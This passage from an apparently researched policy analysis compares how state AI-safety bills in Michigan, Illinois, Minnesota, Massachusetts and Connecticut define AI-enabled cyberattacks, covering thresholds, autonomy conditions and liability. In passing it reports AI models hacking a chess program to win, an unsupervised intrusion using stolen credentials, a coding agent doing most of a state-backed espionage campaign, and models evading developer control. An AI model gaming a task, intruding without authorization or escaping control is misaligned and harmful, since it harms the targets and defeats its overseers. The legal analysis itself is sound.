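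The Senate Committee on Commerce, Consumer Protection and International Affairs approved the bill on April 15. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *2026 Regular Session* (2026), Senator Edward Price moved to report it favorably and nobody objected. The Senate moved it to the final-passage stage on April 20. The bill history in the Louisiana Legislature's *SB474* (2026) shows that senators adopted the floor amendments the next day, then returned the bill to the calendar "subject to call", where it would wait until someone brought it up again. The page showed no later action as of late August, and the Senate never held a final vote.

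Federal pressure is a plausible explanation. Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026) reported on April 1 that legislators had abandoned at least a third of the state's nearly 20 AI bills. They feared losing federal broadband money under President Trump's executive order, and some said Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to withdraw their bills. Senate President Cameron Henry had spoken to the White House twice about AI legislation. The only AI bills that had reached a floor vote by then dealt with sexual content involving children, and SB 474 had no child-safety provisions.

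However, the article does not mention SB 474, and the pressure was already public when the committee approved the bill. Miller was also still correcting the bill's cross-references on the day it stalled, which suggests he had not given up on a vote much before then.

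## Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506: attacks assisted by a model

Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 cover a cyberattack even if a person leads it, as long as an AI model helps. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, filed the Illinois bill on February 7, 2025, and Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill on June 24. Both bills came before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, and they resemble its earlier drafts, which also had no autonomy condition for cyberattacks.

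### SB 53's drafts and their relatives

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that legislators amended SB 53 seven times in 2025. In their analyses of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the cyberattack clause in the March 27 version, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the clause in the July 8 version. The table compares these two versions with the Illinois and Michigan texts. All of them use a damage threshold of more than $1 billion.

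| Text (2025) | Cyberattack item | Casualty threshold | Link between developer and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 as filed, February 7 | "A cyber-attack" | More than 100 | "Will result in" |
| HB 3506, committee amendment, March 18 | "A cyber-attack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | More than 100 | "Will result in" |
| SB 53, March 27 | "A cyberattack" | More than 100 | "Will result in" |
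| HB 4668, June 24 | "A cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | More than 100 | "Will result in" |
| SB 53, July 8 | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | More than 100 | "Materially contribute" |
| SB 53 as signed, September 29 | A cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | More than 50 | "Materially contribute" |

The early texts are too similar to be independent. Illinois HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, as Didech filed it, defines "critical risk" in almost the same words as SB 53's March draft. Both also cover crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" and that a model commits with "limited human intervention".

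Part of the Illinois text goes back further, to California's vetoed SB 1047. HB 3506's definition of "employee" mentions people who address "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", but the bill does not define any of those terms, which look like leftovers from SB 1047.

Michigan's bill is closest to the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), the committee amendment from March. The two cyberattack items differ only by a hyphen, and both texts require a transparency report every 90 days and a published audit. Didech filed a second *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) on April 8 that kept the cyberattack item but changed the reporting interval to 180 days and dropped the duty to publish the audit. Since HB 4668 matches the March amendment on reporting and audits, its drafter probably worked from that amendment or from a template on which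 the amendment was based.

The Secure AI Project, which later backed the Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah bills, is the most likely link between California and Michigan. It was one of three sponsors of SB 53 (in California, organizations can sponsor a bill), and it testified for HB 4668. It is less clear what role, if any, it had in HB 3506.

The dates make a simple chain of copying unlikely. The Illinois bill included the words "assisted by" nine days before a version of SB 53 that still referred only to "a cyberattack", and California's bill had wording similar to Illinois's by July. Drafters in the two states may have been revising the same template at different speeds.

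By September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill, California legislators had dropped "assist," applied the autonomy condition to cyberattacks, and added the exclusion for publicly accessible information. The final law therefore covers fewer kinds of attack than the July draft did, but its casualty threshold is half as high.

The July draft also made any theft of a model's weights reportable, even if no one was hurt, which helps explain why the Nebraska and Tennessee bills had that rule.

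### Michigan's separate category

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines critical risk by listing incidents, including the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a foundation model, and conduct by a model that would be a crime if an individual committed it. The crime item requires "limited human intervention", a looser version of California's autonomy condition, but the cyberattack item has no such requirement.

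Michigan's bill therefore covers an attack on a hospital network in which a gang approves each of the model's steps, provided the harm is large enough. It also covers a break-in by a person following a model's written instructions, which probably falls outside even the broader reading of Utah's bill. An attack by an unsupervised model qualifies too, because the model conducts it.

The phrase "assisted by" sets no minimum level of help. SB 1047 required "precise instructions", and Louisiana's bill requires that the model "materially" facilitate an attack. Read literally, Michigan's bill would count a model as having assisted an attack if it translated a ransom note or fixed a typing error in the attacker's script. Other parts of the definition have to exclude such trivial help.

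The words "will result in" exclude some attacks assisted by a model, because they set a stricter standard than SB 53's "materially contribute". If a skilled gang would have carried out the same attack a few days later without the model, the model's help may have been a material contribution, but it is harder to say that the developer's work resulted in the harm.

Michigan's rule on intervening individuals probably excludes more. Harm that a person inflicts counts "only if the large developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The ransom note would not meet this test, but a working exploit for a flaw the gang could not have found itself probably would.

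HB 4668, however, puts this rule in an odd place. It is the fourth item in the list of incidents, as though it were another kind of attack. In HB 3506, the rule follows the list and limits the whole definition: harm by an "intervening human actor" does not result from the developer's activities unless those activities made it substantially easier or more likely. This also settles an old argument in the law of causation over whether a criminal's free choice breaks the link between the harm and whoever supplied the means.

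A court would probably treat Michigan's fourth item as a limit on the other three, since otherwise it would have no purpose and the words "only if" would be strange. Read literally, though, the item limits nothing, because an assisted cyberattack already qualifies under the second item, which does not mention how much the developer helped. Moving the fourth item out of the list would have removed the ambiguity.

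### Thresholds and missing exclusions

HB 4668 sets its threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, twice California's number, or more than $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". Because the bill includes money, funds drained from bank accounts are easier to count toward the threshold than under SB 53, which refers only to property. "Damages" here probably means harm, rather than its usual meaning of compensation awarded by a court, because the Illinois text has "damage" in the same place.

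HB 3506 has the same two thresholds, and Didech's amendments did not alter them. The March amendment changed the kind of risk that counts from "non-trivial" to "material", which gave developers more room to ignore remote possibilities. It also removed an item on models that evade their developer's or user's control. Michigan's bill has no such item either, although developers would have to explain how their tests account for that possibility.

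HB 4668 sets its damage threshold at $1 billion, but Nichols, writing for Michigan Advance, and *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) both reported it as $100 million. The mistake may come from the definition of a large developer, which includes a $100 million figure. The summary by Michigan's House Fiscal Agency, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), gives the threshold as "$1.0 million". *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, by the Lansing news service MIRS, gives the correct amount.

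A company is a large developer if the foundation models it developed in the preceding 12 months had a total computing cost of at least $100 million and it has developed at least one model that used $5 million of computing. MIRS describes these as alternatives, but the bill requires both. The bill sets no threshold for revenue or computing operations. Once a company qualifies, the definition of critical risk covers all its foundation models, including small ones, though the company's published protocol can leave out models that pose only a limited risk.

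Neither bill has California's exclusions, so a technique that anyone can find in a textbook could still count as assistance, subject to the rule on intervening individuals. A lawful operation by a federal intelligence agency could also be covered if a model helped and the harm was large enough. Neither bill specifies whether a fall in a company's share price counts as damage.

### What the definition would have required

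Michigan's HB 4668 would have required a large developer to publish and follow a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a frontier AI framework. The developer's transparency report, due every 90 days, would have covered "each type of critical risk" for which its assessment had changed. Because cyberattacks are a separate type, the developer would have had to assess the cyber capability of whichever of its models was most dangerous without safeguards, even if that model was unreleased. SB 53 does not require a separate assessment for cyberattacks.

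Michigan's Attorney General could also have sought a court order against a developer whose activities presented "an imminent critical risk", even if the developer had not broken a rule. If the state learned that a gang was about to use a company's model to attack a power grid, it could have asked a judge to make the company cut off access. The assistance clause would matter most in such a case, because under California's wording the company could argue that the gang was supervising the model.

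Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) said that the bill could make companies "liable for preventing cyberattacks". This is only loosely true because, as in Tennessee's bill, the fines (up to $1 million per violation) are for breaking the bill's rules, not for the attack itself. However, the court could consider whether a violation led, or could have led, to a critical risk materializing.

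HB 3506 comes closer to liability by listing factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer breached its ordinary duty to take reasonable care about critical risks. They include the quality of its protocol, how its risk management compares with that of other developers, how responsibly it informed the public, and whether the benefit to society outweighed the risk. The list does not create a right to sue, but a victim of an AI-assisted attack could have relied on it in a negligence case. Michigan's bill omits the list. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Wiener took the same approach in California, announcing the July draft of SB 53 with the words "No liability".

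### Whether attacks led by people should count

The main argument for covering assisted attacks is that people are likely to lead most serious attacks, so a clause limited to unsupervised models would leave out much of the danger. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group, told Michigan legislators that AI could let criminals or foreign adversaries carry out sophisticated attacks that adapt to the response.

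The California Assembly committee made a more careful version of the argument in July 2025, when SB 53 still said "conduct or assist". It started from the test recommended by Newsom's expert working group, which is whether AI models add risk beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee wrote that a large cyberattack once needed a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write malware and find exploitable flaws. By this test, help for a human attacker matters because it increases the number of people who can do serious damage.

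A case from later that year supports this view. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on companies and government agencies. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people choosing the targets and stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

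Michigan's wording clearly covers that kind of attack. Whether California's does depends on whether a few human decisions amount to "meaningful" supervision. A developer could argue that they do, because choosing the victim and approving the break-in matter most, while the state could reply that a person who approves five steps out of thousands has not supervised the rest. The campaign itself would have been too small for either definition, since Anthropic reported espionage and not mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, but a developer has to consider what a larger one could do.

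The opposing argument is that attackers and defenders ask for the same help. Someone hired to test a company's network looks for the same flaws as an intruder. The attackers in the campaign that Anthropic described told the model they worked for a legitimate security firm, and they mostly used testing tools that anyone can download. If every kind of assistance counts, a cautious developer might refuse useful security work or treat every model that writes good code as a critical risk.

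Supporters can answer part of this by pointing out that ordinary tools and public knowledge rarely make a billion-dollar attack "substantially easier", and that a developer whose model does pose such a risk has to explain how it manages the risk but does not have to withdraw the model. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told the Michigan committee, according to Nichols, that the largest AI companies already had such protocols voluntarily.

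HB 4668 does not say whether "easier" means easier than with a search engine, with freely available hacking tools or with a rival's model. If the comparison is with rival models, each developer could argue that its own model adds nothing because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. California's exclusion for public information avoids this problem by comparing the model's output with sources "other than a foundation model". Michigan could have added that exclusion and still covered human-led attacks.

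A human criminal's existing responsibility for the crime is a weak defense of the autonomy condition, because SB 53 covers expert-level help with a biological weapon even though the person who releases it is already a murderer under existing law. A better reason to treat cyberattacks differently is that requests for help with hacking are often legitimate, unlike most requests for help with nerve agents. That justifies a higher standard for assistance with cyberattacks, such as "expert-level" or "material" help, but not the exclusion of all supervised attacks.

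The business groups that opposed the bills made more general arguments. The Michigan Chamber warned in *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) that HB 4668 could do "more harm than good for open-source innovation and AI safety". The point about open source is relevant to the assistance clause because a company that publishes its model's weights cannot see what strangers do with them or cut off a gang that uses the model in an attack. The company could still test how much help the model gives attackers before publishing it, which is most of what the bill requires.

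The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, objected that HB 4668 and a companion bill penalize conduct that is already illegal and would lead to class-action lawsuits. The first objection fits the companion bill better, since no Michigan law already required AI developers to publish safety protocols, as HB 4668 would. The second has little support in the text of HB 4668. The bill lets the Attorney General sue over protocols and audits and employees sue over retaliation, but gives no one else a right to sue.

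The evidence since 2025 supports more than one kind of clause. Nobody directed the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, so attacks that meet California's condition do occur. In Anthropic's case, people gave a model most of the work but made the important choices themselves. Michigan's wording covers both kinds of attack. A better clause would probably also cover both, require the model's help to be substantial, and specify the baseline for measuring that help.

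### Hearings and status

Michigan's House Judiciary Committee heard HB 4668 on June 25, 2025, the day after Lightner introduced it. Kroth told members about AI models that hacked a chess program when they were losing. "Hacking to win at chess is almost funny", he said, but less so with health care or industrial control systems "on the other side of the board". Representative Douglas Wozniak asked who would be legally responsible if a system like that reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth answered that the developer "can be held accountable", though HB 4668 would not have made the developer liable for the crime itself.

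The committee also considered Lightner's companion bill, HB 4667, which would create an eight-year felony for using AI to commit a crime and a four-year felony for supplying an AI system so that someone else can commit one. Lightner said it would treat AI as "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty". Together, the bills would have punished a hacker for using a model and required the model's developer to plan for such misuse. Representative Kelly Breen, a Democrat, worried that the eight-year felony could apply to a prank call.

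The committee reported HB 4668 without amendment on September 10, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025). The bill went to the Communications and Technology Committee the next day, and the House moved it to the Regulatory Reform Committee on September 18. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4668* (2025) listed no later action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if the Legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026, when the two-year session closes.

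HB 3506 got slightly further. On March 20, 2025, the House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, and IT Committee approved the amended bill 7 to 4, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025). The bill reached the second of three readings in the House six days later. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and the risk to trade secrets. On April 11 the House sent it back to the Rules Committee, along with Didech's second amendment, which members had not adopted. FastDemocracy's *HB 3506* (2025) lists only one later action, the addition of Representative Matt Hanson as a co-sponsor in January 2026.

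Capitol News Illinois reported that Didech was the House sponsor of SB 315 in 2026. That bill used California's wording and, unlike his HB 3506, became law. It therefore includes the autonomy condition that HB 3506 lacked.

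## Illinois SB 3444, Minnesota, Massachusetts and Connecticut: whether cyberattack is named at all

In the 2026 session that produced SB 315, Illinois senators also considered SB 3444, a bill to protect AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. It does not list cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe can happen, and Minnesota's HF 4532 appears to leave them out too. Massachusetts senators copied California's cyberattack clause into two bills. Connecticut enacted a version that defines "cyberattack", which the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not.

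| Text | Defined term | Cyberattack named? | Casualty threshold | Damage threshold | What the definition affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Critical harm | No | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Developers' immunity from lawsuits |
| Minnesota HF 4532, as summarized | Critical harm | Not in the summary | 25 or more | At least $1 million | Safety plans, deployment and lawsuits |
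| Massachusetts S 2630 | Catastrophic risk | Yes, undefined | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Disclosure and incident reports |
| Massachusetts S 3178 | Catastrophic risk | Yes, undefined | 50 or more | At least $1 billion | Disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluations |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Catastrophic risk | Yes, defined | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Whistleblower protection |

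### A shield from lawsuits in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property", that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that involves "no meaningful human intervention" and would be a crime if a human did it.

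This is close to New York's first definition, which also left out cyberattacks. SB 3444 mentions cyber matters only in passing. It gives "cyber and biological risks" as an example of what a federal agency might evaluate, and it calls for developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

SB 3444 uses its definition of critical harm to limit developers' liability, whereas SB 53 and the bills modeled on it use their definitions to impose duties on developers. Under SB 3444, a developer "shall not be held liable" for a critical harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. This would mainly have blocked negligence claims, in which a victim argues that the developer was careless.

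A narrower definition of the harms covered gives developers less to assess and report under SB 53, but it would have exposed them to more lawsuits under SB 3444, because that bill's liability shield covers only critical harms. If SB 3444 had excluded hacking, a hospital ruined by an unsupervised model's attack could still have sued for negligence. But most hacking is a crime, so the shield would probably have applied to a large enough attack.

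Under the bill's thresholds, greater damage could also have given a developer more protection. A developer would have had none in a lawsuit over an attack that cost $900 million, but could have had complete protection if the attack cost $1.1 billion. Some developers might therefore have argued that the damage was larger than the victims claimed. They would also have had a reason to count falls in share prices, which the bill does not exclude, and to combine losses from several attacks, since the bill does not require the losses to come from a single incident.

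The autonomy condition produces an even stranger result. The liability shield applies when a model carries out a break-in by itself, even though the developer may then be the only party worth suing. If a gang approves each step, the harm falls outside the definition and the victims keep their claims against the developer, though the developer could blame the gang.

SB 3444's condition is also easier to meet than California's, because it mentions only "intervention" and not oversight or supervision. If an employee watches a model's activity but never steps in, California's clause might not cover an attack by the model, since the employee was arguably overseeing it. SB 3444 probably would cover the attack, which would benefit the developer.

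SB 3444 offers immunity in exchange for safety work, which can be reasonable, but it requires little that concerns hacking. The protocol must include a "high-level summary" of tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms, with no separate assessment of cyberattacks. A developer could also have qualified by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so a company that already followed SB 53 might have argued that its California documents were enough for immunity in Illinois.

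In April, Tolomia (2026), citing Wired, reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was instead supporting SB 3261, which uses the California clause. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because it took such a weak approach to corporate liability in a state that had led on AI regulation.

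As of April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on February 18. The legislature later passed SB 315, and by August OpenAI was presenting that law as the standard other states should adopt.

### How criminal law can bring cyberattacks back in

SB 3444 covers conduct that would be an offense requiring "intent, recklessness, or negligence" if a human committed it. Hacking is normally such an offense. Illinois's main hacking crime is computer tampering, which includes knowingly accessing a computer, or damaging or altering its data, without the owner's authorization.

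A court applying the bill would ask whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a person had done it. Suppose an unattended model logs in to a hospital network with stolen passwords and encrypts the patient records. A person who did this would commit computer tampering and probably several federal crimes. The attack would therefore be a critical harm if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage.

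SB 3444's list of mental states omits *knowledge*, which Illinois criminal law places between intent and recklessness. Computer tampering is a crime of knowledge, so a literal reading of the bill might exclude it. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would be odd to cover careless crimes and leave out knowing ones. Illinois's HB 3506 and the March 2025 draft of SB 53 have the same gap, so drafters seem to have copied it from each other without much thought.

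The general wording is broader than California's clause in some respects. It includes fraud, so an unsupervised model that falsified a drug trial's safety data could cause a critical harm. It also includes aiding and abetting, so a model that passed stolen passwords to a gang without being asked could fall within the definition, even if the gang carried out the attack.

In other respects, it covers less than SB 53. Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to test its network, and the firm leaves a model running overnight. The model shuts down the intensive care unit, and more than 100 patients die. Someone could call this a cyberattack under SB 53, but computer tampering would be harder to show because the hospital had authorized the access. Lawyers for the victims and for the developer might both be uncertain whether some other crime, such as one based on recklessness, fits what the model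 did.

SB 3444 also does not specify whose criminal law applies. It refers only to "a criminal offense", whereas Utah's bill refers to crimes "under Utah law". If a company in another country were attacked, a court might have to choose between Illinois law, federal law and the law of the place where the damage happened. A clause that names cyberattacks avoids this choice, although people can still dispute what "cyberattack" means.

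### Minnesota's much lower thresholds

Minnesota's HF 4532 seems to depend on criminal law in the same way. track.mn's *Artificial intelligence safety and disclosure requirements established, and civil remedies provided*, a machine-written summary of the bill, describes critical harm as involving weapons or conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The summary does not mention cyberattacks, though it could have left out a mention in the bill. The bill appears to follow the first version of New York's RAISE Act. Both use the term "critical harm", require a "safety and security protocol" and give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

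The thresholds are far lower than New York's, at 25 or more casualties or at least $1 million of damage. The $1 million could be a drafter's or a machine's error for New York's $1 billion, but the casualty threshold is also only a quarter of New York's, so the low figures may be deliberate. According to the summary, serious mental injuries count as well as physical ones.

If the $1 million figure is right, the definition would cover many ordinary hacks. For example, if an unattended model wiped the records of a chain of dental clinics and restoring them cost $1.2 million, this would probably be a critical harm, because Minnesota criminalizes unauthorized computer access and computer damage.

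The summary defines a developer as anyone who has trained at least one AI model, with no minimum computing power or revenue, so HF 4532 could have applied to a university laboratory as well as to OpenAI. The bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That rule is much harder to comply with when a critical harm can be a $1 million hack, because a good coding model could plausibly contribute to one.

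Minnesota's bill would also have let people harmed by a violation sue for damages, and the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A broad definition of critical harm would have exposed developers to more lawsuits, nearly the reverse of its effect under SB 3444.

The House referred HF 4532 to its Commerce Finance and Policy Committee on March 23, 2026. track.mn lists a companion bill, SF 4509, but no later action on HF 4532.

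### Massachusetts: from a copy to a stronger bill

Senator Barry Finegold's first proposal in Massachusetts, S 37, did not follow SB 53. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary, it would have required the highest-risk models to have a "killswitch" that could shut down the whole system and anything derived from it in case of catastrophic misuse.

A legislative committee replaced S 37 with S 2630, which it filed on October 8, 2025, nine days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The replacement, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), contains California's cyberattack clause word for word. It also has the same thresholds, exclusions, list of critical safety incidents and rule on share prices, and it still calls its parts "subdivisions", as California statutes do.

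Like SB 53, S 2630 does not define "cyberattack", and the Attorney General's yearly review of definitions would not cover the word.

The Massachusetts proposal advanced as part of S 3178, a much larger bill on economic development. Section 106 would create a chapter with the same title as California's law. The section keeps the cyberattack clause and the autonomy condition, but counts harm to "not less than" 50 people or "not less than" $1 billion of damage, so exactly 50 victims would be enough.

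S 3178's drafters may have lowered the harm thresholds unintentionally, through a habit of style. They used "not less than" throughout the bill, even where it is plainly a mistake. California requires a developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days, whereas S 3178 literally requires it to wait at least 30 days.

The changes to the incident list look deliberate. S 3178 has the same broader items on model weights and loss of control as Nebraska's bill, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would also require developers to assess whether their models can automate AI research and whether that ability increases catastrophic risk.

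### Evaluations every 120 days

On July 23, 2026, Senator Rush offered an amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that does not change the definition of catastrophic risk but makes much more depend on it. Large frontier developers would publish a risk report at least every 180 days and hire independent evaluators at least every 120 days. The evaluators would make their own assessment of "each type of catastrophic risk" and say whether they disagreed with the company's claims about the level of risk.

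For cyberattacks, this is a stronger check than the Illinois audit, which examines whether a company followed its own framework. If a company reported that its model could not carry out a billion-dollar attack unaided, a Massachusetts evaluator could find that the company's tests were too easy and would publish that finding. The amendment also gives evaluators access to the company's most capable models, which Illinois law does not clearly do.

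It is less clear whether cyberattacks would get their own evaluation. The definition has three numbered items, one of which groups cyberattacks with murder, assault, extortion and theft. If each item is one "type" of risk, an evaluator could discuss cyberattacks briefly in a chapter on autonomous crime. Michigan's bill avoids this by listing cyberattacks separately. Evaluators would also have to decide what "cyberattack" covers, since the term is undefined, and two evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model.

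The Massachusetts Senate approved the package shortly after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). In the Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), Finegold described the goal as "ensuring catastrophic risk never occurs". The text does not go that far, because the state could not use the evaluators' findings to stop a company from developing AI, as Ryan explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

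Ryan also reports that the version the Senate passed included the 120-day reviews, and that the industry was divided over them. Anthropic called the proposal the "clearest and strongest" AI legislation in the country. OpenAI preferred an approach like Illinois's and argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help protect against the dangers legislators feared. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

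The amendment's text offers limited support for OpenAI's point about delay. It schedules evaluations but does not require one before a company releases a model, so a defensive tool could come out between reviews. A company might still delay a release because it feared a critical report or needed its staff to answer evaluators' questions. That drawback is real, but its size is hard to know, and an unsafe hacking model might be worth delaying anyway.

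Google also opposed the language, while the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarizes a September report in The Information. By then a conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill, was considering the package. Healy (2026) explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let legislators hold formal sessions on such bills after July.

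In the Massachusetts House, Representative Cusack proposed a separate version of the clause in *Amendment #166 to H5562*. It used California's definition with its original "more than" thresholds and added evaluations every 180 days. The amendment would have counted a company as a large frontier developer if it had more than $500 million in revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could include a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

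The House seems not to have adopted the proposal, since Ryan wrote in August that House members still had to agree to the AI safeguards. Governor Maura Healey had not included them in her original bill either. Cusack's amendment and the Senate's bill use the same wording on cyberattacks, so a compromise between them would probably keep the clause and leave "cyberattack" undefined.

### Connecticut defines the word

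Connecticut's SB 5 became Public Act 26-15, and its section on frontier developers took effect on October 1, 2026. This made Connecticut the second state with the cyberattack clause in force, three months before New York and Illinois. The section only protects whistleblowers. Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, it does not require developers to publish a framework or report incidents.

The act covers many other subjects, including AI companions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes it as a set of targeted rules that followed the failure of a broader bill, SB 2, in 2025. SB 2 had passed the Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it.

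The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) keeps California's main thresholds and autonomy condition in its definition of catastrophic risk. It omits California's item on models that evade control, so a model's escape from its developer would count only if the model then helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or committed one of the listed crimes.

Under the act, a cyberattack has two parts, and both are necessary:

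- accessing a computer, information system or network, or information on it, without authorization or in a way that exceeds the authorization granted;
- impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

A model that breaks into a hospital network and encrypts its records clearly meets both parts. So does one that breaks into a water plant and changes the chemical settings, because changing them impairs the integrity of the plant's system.

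Copying data without altering it does not meet the second part. If an unsupervised model copied the records of 20 million patients, the hospital's data would still be accurate and available. Security specialists usually aim to protect confidentiality as well as integrity and availability, but Connecticut left out confidentiality. The copying might still count as theft, though it would be hard to show $1 billion of lost property when the hospital still had its records.

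Attacks that flood a website with traffic are harder to classify. They impair availability, but sending requests to a public website may not involve unauthorized access to it. Many attackers first take over thousands of other people's devices and send the traffic from those. Such an attack probably qualifies, because the definition does not require the model to break into the same computer it knocks offline. If the model used servers it had legitimately rented, the attack might not qualify, even if it had the same effect on the website.

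Connecticut's wording on exceeding authorization helps cover AI agents that have real accounts. If a company lets an agent read its customer database and the agent finds a way to delete it, the agent has exceeded its authorization. This is less certain if the agent had permission to delete individual records and deleted all of them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose did not exceed his authorized access under the federal hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database. Connecticut's wording is different, but a developer could similarly argue that an agent does not exceed its authorization by misusing access it was given.

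The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much the second part of Connecticut's definition can matter. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials, so the access was unauthorized, but whether it counts as a cyberattack would depend on whether the models altered or disrupted anything.

### Other changes in Connecticut's text

Connecticut's damage threshold differs slightly from California's. It requires either more than $1 billion in damage to property or the loss of more than $1 billion of property. If an attack damaged $600 million of equipment and destroyed another $600 million of data, a developer could argue that neither amount met the threshold. California's wording, "damage to, or loss of, property", makes it easier to add the two together.

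Connecticut's act also excludes equity from property altogether, whereas California excludes only a loss in the value of equity. If a model stole $2 billion of shares from brokerage accounts, the stolen shares might count as lost property under California's rule but not under Connecticut's.

Connecticut's final act, SB 5, does not define "frontier model". An early draft (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) referred to a developer's "foundation model", and a Senate amendment changed this to "frontier model". The law firm Hunton notes that Connecticut put the computing threshold in the definition of "frontier developer" instead. A court would probably treat a frontier model as one trained above that threshold, but the act leaves some doubt about whether a frontier developer's smaller models also count.

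### What the definition does for employees

Connecticut protects employees responsible for handling catastrophic risks under nearly the same test as California. By January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must also set up a process for anonymous internal reports and share those reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly.

A narrower definition of a cyberattack protects fewer of these reports. An employee who warned that a model might copy hospital records could have a weaker claim than one who warned that it might delete them. But employees need only a reasonable basis for their belief, not proof that an attack would meet every part of the definition. A model that can break into a network to copy files can often damage them too.

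The act also bars developers from punishing whistleblowers as defined in existing Connecticut law, whether or not their reports concern catastrophic risk. That definition covers employees who report suspected violations of the law to public bodies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An employee who told the police that a gang was using the company's model to attack hospitals could rely on this rule.

A developer that breaks the rules in this section faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an order against the developer, which is likely to matter more than the fine to a company with over $500 million in annual revenue.

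## What "cyberattack" means when a bill does not define it

Outside Connecticut, every enacted cyberattack clause leaves "cyberattack" undefined, as do Michigan's HB 4668, Nebraska's LB 1083 and Utah's HB 286. No court appears to have interpreted the clause yet. A judge or agency interpreting it would probably look at ordinary usage, the surrounding words, related state laws and federal definitions, and these do not all support the same meaning.

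### How a court would approach the word

Courts normally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, often using a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines a cyberattack as an attempt to gain illegal access to a computer to cause damage or harm. That covers a failed break-in, but it may not cover knocking a website offline with a flood of traffic, which most people would call a cyberattack even though it doesn't involve breaking into anything.

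A court could instead treat "cyberattack" as a technical term. Under Michigan's general statute on interpretation, judges must give ordinary words their common meaning and technical words their technical meaning, and "cyberattack" could be either. Treating it as technical would do little to settle its meaning, because specialists define it differently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber attack* limits the term to deliberate acts that seriously compromise "national security, stability or economic prosperity", and notes that "multiple global definitions" exist.

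The rest of the clause is more helpful. SB 53 covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This condition does not apply to the word "cyberattack", which comes before it. Illinois and Nebraska copied this structure. Utah uses a different word order but also applies the condition only to the other crimes, and Michigan lists cyberattacks as a separate item.

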